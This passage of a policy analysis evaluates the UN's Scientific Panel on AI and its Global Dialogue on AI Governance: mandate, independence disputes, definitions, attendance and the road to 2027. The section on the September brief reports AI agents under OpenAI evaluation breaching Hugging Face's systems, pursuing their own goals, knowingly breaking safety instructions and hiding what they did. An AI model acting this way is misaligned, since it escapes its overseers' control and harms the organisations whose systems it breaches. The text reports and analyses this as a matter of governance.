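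The co-chairs also overstated what the Dialogue's mandate allows it to do. Ressa told journalists that the prescribing would happen at the Dialogue in Geneva, where governments would take part. But the Dialogue cannot make decisions, so no one currently has the job of turning the Panel's findings into policy. When a journalist asked what the Panel would do if governments and companies ignored it, Ressa said, speaking for herself, that the press would have to take the facts to the public.

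### The September brief

In July the Panel named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments as possible subjects for its thematic briefs. During the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, which led the Panel to change the order of its work. It released an assessment on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly.

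The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) uses "loss of control" to mean that people have no dependable way to steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or shut it down. Bengio named three conditions for it, all of which were present in the incident: a goal that differs from what people intended, the capability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allow it.

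The Panel draws two lessons. The simpler is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Stopping this incident therefore does not show that people can control more capable agents. The brief separates what happened from what might happen later and does not predict a severe loss of control. It handles uncertainty better than parts of the July report do, although the press release is less measured and describes the traditional model of safeguarding as "unravelling".

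The brief is the best evidence so far that the Panel can keep up with AI. Governments could not have approved such a text line by line in the time available. Negotiators dropped an explicit early-warning role from the plans for the Panel in 2025, but the UN's FAQ describes the Panel as an early-warning system, and the Panel acted as one in September.

Working quickly had some drawbacks. The Panel issued the brief as an "advance unedited version", and the press release repeats a sentence within one quotation. The subject was also close to Bengio's long-standing concern, which will not reassure people who think he has too much influence over the agenda. But the incident was real and involved two well-known companies, so a panel on AI risk could hardly have ignored it.

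The Panel's brief may cause trouble by suggesting that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", a phrase that UN diplomats associate with the Security Council. The US already thinks both AI bodies exceed the UN's mandate, and the founding resolution excludes military AI from their scope.

### Disputes over the Panel's independence

Tucker and colleagues, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, argue that the Panel has not shown that it is independent of governments or industry. Their case is weaker on governments. They say it is unclear whether states filter the Panel's work, but no government or UN office approves its findings, and the Panel states in the report that it had full discretion over the content. They are right that the Panel cannot choose its own calendar and has not explained how it selects topics. They also think the Panel gave too much attention to catastrophic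 risk and too little to the harms of existing systems.

They have a stronger case on industry. Members must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, but the Panel has not published individual declarations. Tucker and colleagues compare the Panel with three other bodies. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's form in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The Panel is no less open than the IPCC about individual declarations, but nobody outside the Panel knows who reviews them or when a member has to step aside.

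People outside the technology companies also have interests of this kind. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page lists Bengio as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. A finding that current training methods are unsafe could help such an organisation raise money. This is a good reason to publish everyone's declarations, but not to exclude him, since almost anyone who knows the subject well has some stake in it.

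Another complaint, made by Tucker and colleagues, is that the Panel relies too heavily on evidence from AI developers and people close to them, even though it warns that developers largely design the methods for evaluating their own systems. This is only partly fair, because the report's main charts of progress use data from Epoch AI and METR, two research organisations that are not AI developers. But the complaint does apply to a passage on cyber capabilities that the security blog flyingpenguin criticises in *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*. The passage's account of what Anthropic's Mythos model can do depends mainly on Anthropic's own announcement and a post from Mozilla, which had used the model to find flaws in its browser. Independent evidence on a restricted model was probably scarce, but the Panel could still have marked which figures came from the company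 that built it.

The dispute over donors intensified in September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". These ties do not prove that a donor influenced any finding, and the September brief, published four days before the article, was not favourable to OpenAI. But they make it harder to defend keeping the donation amounts and the members' declarations private.

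Tucker and colleagues propose several remedies:

- a published method for reaching conclusions, including what counts as consensus and what happens to minority views
- summaries of meetings, and answers to outside comments
- individual declarations, with a standing committee that can exclude a member from a subject
- pooled donations, so that no donor's money supports a particular output
- a firewall between the scientific work and the UN digital office, which has policy aims of its own

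On the last point, the UN has said publicly that the secretariat does not direct the science. As of early December 2026, neither rules for settling disagreements nor individual declarations of interest seem to have appeared. Tucker and colleagues think the Panel could publish its method and meeting records on its own authority, but that declarations, funding and the firewall are up to member states and the UN Secretariat. Publishing declarations would take very little work, whoever orders it. Tucker and colleagues' article carries two disclosures that fit in a few lines at the bottom of a web page. The article notes that Dignum served on the UN body that recommended the Panel, and its publisher adds that it has taken money from the Omidyar Network, which is connected to one of the Panel's donors.

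### A definition that leaves out developers

The Panel defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and infer from inputs how to generate outputs. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares this with earlier definitions. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems that people design to operate with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped both references. The EU's 2024 AI Act restored the reference to design, but the Panel's definition mentions neither design nor objectives.

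Salvaggio worries that governments will copy the wording and that their policies will then neglect the people who build AI. The concern is reasonable, because legislators often copy a definition without the chapters around it. The Panel discusses those people at length elsewhere in the report, noting that companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025 and that private firms make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. It could fix the definition in 2027 by adding that people design AI systems and set or shape their objectives.

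Salvaggio also blames the wording on Bengio's focus on catastrophic risk. This is a guess, because the Panel has not published who drafted what.

### Has anyone used the report?

The Secretary-General sent the report to every government on the day of its release, and more than 30 Panel members were due to attend the Dialogue the following week. However, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page offers the full 58-page text only in English and French. The other four official UN languages, including Arabic and Spanish, have only the three-page executive summary.

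No law, court judgment, regulator's decision or Assembly resolution appears to have cited the report as a justification. The recorded uses are by researchers, such as the Fudan commentators and Tanner and colleagues, who took their figures on computing power from the Panel. Neither use meets the standard for a respected expert body that governments use.

Five months is a short time, however. California's expert group cited the International AI Safety Report about five months after its first full edition, even though the governor had already asked the group for advice on the same subject. The lack of an official citation so far should therefore lower the Panel's chances only slightly. Britain, at least, could plausibly use the Panel's September brief, which reviews how aviation, medicine and other high-risk fields handle incidents, because it wants the G20 to agree on the disclosure of AI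 incidents in 2027.

### The Panel's score so far

| Test | Evidence by early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the conclusions | The 40 experts, by a method they have not published | Like neither precedent |
| Must a decision-making body respond | None has to, and none appears to have done so | Like the IGF |
| Is the money secure | UN staff and four donors, with no published amounts | Weaker than the IGF, which publishes amounts and has reserves |
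| Do the leading states and firms take part | American and Chinese scientists and company employees serve as individuals; the US government voted against the appointments | Like the IGF at best |
| Does the mandate continue | The Panel has reported in its first year; the Assembly has yet to review it | Not yet tested |

The Panel has not moved towards the IPCC's model of government approval, but in July it made governments an offer that the founding resolution did not require, writing that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". Developing countries that lost the argument over a plenary could use this offer to request briefs on subjects that matter to them. The Panel would have to keep control of what the briefs say, and ideally it would publish the requests.

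The UN promised in its FAQ that the Panel's "inaugural annual report" would come in July, but the Panel delivered only a preliminary report. This should still count as the annual report when judging whether the Panel has lapsed, because the Panel issued it for the Dialogue, as the resolution requires. The Panel has promised its first comprehensive report in 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). That report has to be ready by early May, only ten months after the preliminary one, to be useful at the second Dialogue. The Panel has also promised structured consultations with scientists, which would address the lack of outside review but take up part of that time. It has not committed to a confidence scale or a published method for handling dissent.

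## The Dialogue's first session and its route to 2027

The Panel presented its preliminary report at the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Most of the world's governments attended, and the meeting ended without an agreed text, as they had intended. In 2027 they have a harder task, because they must try to agree on common understandings.

### Preparation and written submissions

The President of the General Assembly appointed the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, as co-chairs on 31 October 2025. They grouped the seven subjects in the founding resolution into four themes, which the UN published for comment:

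- the opportunities and wider effects of AI
- gaps between countries in skills, computing power and access
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including the compatibility of national rules
- human rights, transparency and human oversight

About six months of consultations produced more than 1,500 written submissions. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that over half came from Asia and Africa and that civil society groups sent the largest share. Aneja and Gupta praise the co-chairs for also asking what the Dialogue could add to existing initiatives instead of taking its value for granted.

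Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Organisations also wanted different things from the meeting. The OECD (2026) hoped it would help make national approaches compatible. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, wanted industry to take part on an equal footing with governments. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) asked for recommendations on which uses of AI to prohibit. The Dialogue can help officials compare their rules, but it has no procedure for adopting recommendations.

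### Two days in Geneva

After the opening ceremony, the Panel had an hour to present its report. The United Nations scheduled about three and a half of the meeting's fifteen hours solely for government statements. The four thematic discussions ran two at a time, so a country with one delegate had to miss half of them. The organisers also held a session on existing AI governance initiatives and a closing exchange called the "Dialogue of Dialogues".

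At the opening, Secretary-General Guterres proposed an AI child safety pledge, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. He also repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons, although military AI is outside the Dialogue's remit. The meeting had no means of adopting these proposals.

The most tangible product was an expanded online directory of the UN's own AI work. In its December 2025 review of internet policy, the General Assembly had asked UN agencies to map their AI training and fellowships and to report to the Dialogue. In the automatic transcript of the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a UNESCO official counts 623 initiatives, only 87 of which involve more than one UN body. A ministry looking for training could use the directory, but most of what it lists would exist without the Dialogue. The Assembly's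 request matters more because it shows that the Assembly can give the Dialogue work through other resolutions.

### How many people came

The attendance figures differ widely. The day after the meeting, the co-chairs said 2,200 people from over 100 countries took part, according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Their written summary lists more than 3,000 participants, 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations, as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) puts the total at over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries.

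Nobody seems to have explained the differences. The figures from 8 July were probably rough early counts. The highest figures may include people who registered but did not come, or who were in Geneva for the two other UN technology events that week. The figure of 163 countries, about 84% of UN members, is the safest because the co-chairs had two months to check it and the United Nations uses it too.

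Sixty ministers attended over two days, which is a good turnout for a new forum and compares well with the IGF's turnout of senior officials in 2025. But the Dialogue benefited from being new, and many officials had other reasons to be in Geneva, so the New York meeting will be a fairer test of its appeal.

### Four areas of convergence

The co-chairs published their 18-page summary on 8 September. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's digital office (ODET), lists the four areas where they saw views converging.

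| Subject | What the co-chairs recorded | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities and risks | AI is promising if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as gaining access | Which risks, and who weighs them |
| Divides between countries | Closing them takes sustained investment, cooperation and access to technology | How much money, from whom and by when |
| Human rights | Everyone must consider them throughout AI's life cycle, especially the protection of children | Which rights, and what developers or states must do |
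| Cooperation | Nobody can govern AI alone; approaches should be compatible; the UN is a distinctive place to meet | Which rules to align, and how |

These four points are very general. Almost any government could accept the first three without changing a law or a budget, and the US is the only major power that has openly rejected the UN role in the fourth. Safety was one of the meeting's themes, and most groups other than governments had ranked it first, but none of the four points is about the safety of advanced AI systems. Only the point about compatible rules comes from that theme.

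Governments also agree less on human rights than it appears. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a legal analysis, finds no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement by the G77 and China. Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights either, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law. Leaving a subject out of a short speech does not mean opposing it, but the omissions suggest that governments would struggle to agree on stronger wording.

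According to the Center on International Cooperation, the co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". These cover most of what governments would have to settle.

In January, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) had proposed using the first two Dialogues to build a roadmap that governments could negotiate. The roadmap's six parts included a shared framework for testing the most capable models, a scheme for access to computing power, and a mechanism for aligning rules. The co-chairs recorded a need for access to computing power and for aligned rules, but no mechanism for either. The roadmap was ambitious for a forum that does not negotiate, and Camelli and de Mooij did not expect the first session to complete it.

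### How governments treated the Panel's report

Governments received the Panel's report and some used it, but the meeting did not endorse it. The founding resolution requires only that the report be presented. According to a UN transcript, at least one speaker cited the report for the figure of 118 countries left out of the main AI discussions, although that figure came from the UN's advisory body in 2024. The EU told the meeting that discussions should rest on a credible and independent scientific baseline.

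Some experts who discussed the summer's meetings with Tanner and colleagues thought the report had helped the UN talk about safety and security as well as capacity-building. If so, little of that effect remained by the time the co-chairs listed their areas of convergence.

Finlay and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, led the Dialogue's work on safety and want a formal channel from the Panel into the 2027 talks. They complain in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) that scientists and diplomats work on separate tracks with no structured way to talk to each other. The Panel does have exchanges with the General Assembly, but those are not part of the talks on common understandings. Inviting the Panel's co-chairs to brief negotiators would presumably need no new resolution, and it would not give governments control over the science.

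### Does the talk lead anywhere?

Aneja and Gupta think the Dialogue has no clear path from discussion to action. The UN can bring people together, but it has no authority to turn what they say in Geneva into enforceable commitments. Researchers and civil society groups had documented many of the harms under discussion years earlier, so another forum for describing them adds little. Aneja and Gupta also fault the Dialogue for assuming that more access to AI is always good and for rarely naming the companies and governments responsible for harm.

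Aneja and Gupta are right about the missing path, but their main remedy is unrealistic. They want mandatory disclosure, enforceable red lines and clear obligations for developers. Governments removed much weaker provisions from the founding resolution three times in 2025, and nothing in Geneva suggests they have changed their minds. Two of the pair's other ideas are more practical. The Dialogue could separate well-documented harms from questions that still need debate, and give regulators tools such as model procurement standards. It could also build up recurring regional meetings. The IGF's best results came from this kind of work between its annual meetings.

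Five civil society coalitions were more positive, calling the Dialogue an important start in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), but they had many complaints about how it worked. They report that women and Indigenous Peoples had too little representation and that other participants had few chances to engage governments directly. They ask for help with visas and at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels. They also wanted the co-chairs' summary to adopt a precautionary approach and list uses of AI that governments should ban or suspend, including biometric mass surveillance and harmful social scoring. The four areas of convergence reflect neither request.

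Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports a similar view from one session of a meeting in Geneva on 8 July, where only 19 of the 180 participants came from governments. Participants in that session thought international AI governance had created places to talk but had not shown how anyone's contributions affect the results. The next co-chairs could address part of this complaint with little effort by publishing which proposals they took up and why they set others aside.

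The first co-chairs argue that a forum open to every country is valuable in itself, because no government or company can govern AI alone. The Center on International Cooperation agrees that universal membership gives the UN a legitimacy that the G7, the OECD and the AI summits lack, but adds that the same membership makes it harder to agree on anything beyond the minimum every country will accept.

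The co-chairs' argument is sound but incomplete. Dozens of governments had no other place to question the Panel's scientists or to tell richer countries what they needed, and they came in large numbers. But universal membership helps govern AI only if it eventually changes what some government or company does, and there is no example of that from the first session, though it is early to expect one.

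### What the common understandings could do

The 2027 co-chairs have to lead the consultations on common understandings, a duty that the organisers of the IGF and the STI Forum do not have. Governments must agree on the wording of a common understanding, which they do not have to do for a summary. These consultations are the only feature of the Dialogue that goes beyond discussion.

Governments could use the understandings to choose a few priorities, ask the Panel for briefs on them and suggest how the review should strengthen both bodies. They could also ask companies to report serious incidents voluntarily. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want a common reference baseline for safety, built from existing texts such as the OECD's principles and the commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Governments could endorse such a baseline without writing new rules.

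But the understandings could not legally bind states or companies, and they could not cover military AI. Nor could they release UN money or extend the mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue, which only the Assembly can do. They would gain the Assembly's authority only if the review's negotiators included them in its outcome document, and those negotiators could rewrite or ignore them. Their main effect would be political. Other governments could remind a state of what it had accepted, much as they can with a summary approved by the IPCC.

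Capacity-building will probably dominate these consultations because only governments will take part, and they ranked it first. EJIL: Talk! describes access to AI, together with the ability to govern it, as the subject most likely to produce commitments. Agreement in principle should be easy, but specific promises will be much harder because the countries and companies that own the computing power would have to share it or pay for it.

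Child protection looks like the topic most likely to produce a substantive text. The co-chairs singled it out, Guterres proposed a pledge on it, and the Panel has planned a brief on it. In June, the G7 leaders called for age-appropriate AI systems and coordinated action against AI-generated sexual abuse material. Governments at the UN could reuse that language.

Negotiators will probably aim for consensus, which would let any determined government weaken the text. If they don't reach consensus, the co-chairs could publish a list under their own names, but this would be little more than a second summary.

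### Preparing for New York

Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea became co-chairs on 16 October 2026, about six and a half months before the meeting on 3–4 May. Their predecessors had just over eight months and did not have to obtain an agreement. The consultations feed into a review in September, so they could presumably continue after May. Saint Kitts and Nevis is one of the smallest members of the UN and will probably rely heavily on the secretariat.

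That secretariat includes the Secretary-General's office, which gets a new head in January, in the middle of the preparations (UN, 2026). *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok et al., 2026) points out that Guterres is leaving at a critical time for AI governance, after a decade in office.

As of early December, the UN had announced the dates and the co-chairs but apparently no themes, programme or timetable for the consultations. Civil society groups have urged the co-chairs to consult people at the IGF's meeting in Nairobi in mid-December. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora also want a trust fund, like the IPCC's, to help poorer participants attend.

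The Panel's full report may come too late to shape the common understandings. Thematic briefs published during the winter would reach negotiators sooner, especially the planned ones on child safety and on which governance instruments work.

### The Dialogue's score so far

After one session, the Dialogue resembles the IGF on most of the tests. Its mandate is the least certain part. Under the founding resolution, as reproduced in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the Dialogue "initially" meets alongside two other UN events, which suggests that governments expected it to continue. Still, some observers think New York will be the last meeting, perhaps because governments fixed only the first two venues.

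| Test | Evidence by early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the conclusions | The co-chairs wrote the summary, and governments did not adopt it | Like the IGF; an agreed text in 2027 would change this |
| Must a decision-making body respond | The Assembly's review will receive any common understandings but does not have to adopt them | Slightly stronger than the IGF |
| Is the money secure | Borrowed UN staff and voluntary gifts, with no new regular budget | Like the IGF: enough to hold a meeting |
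| Do the leading states and firms take part | Over 60 ministers and many companies came; the US took part at working level | Like the IGF |
| Does the mandate continue | A second session has a date; the Assembly has yet to review the mandate | Not yet tested |
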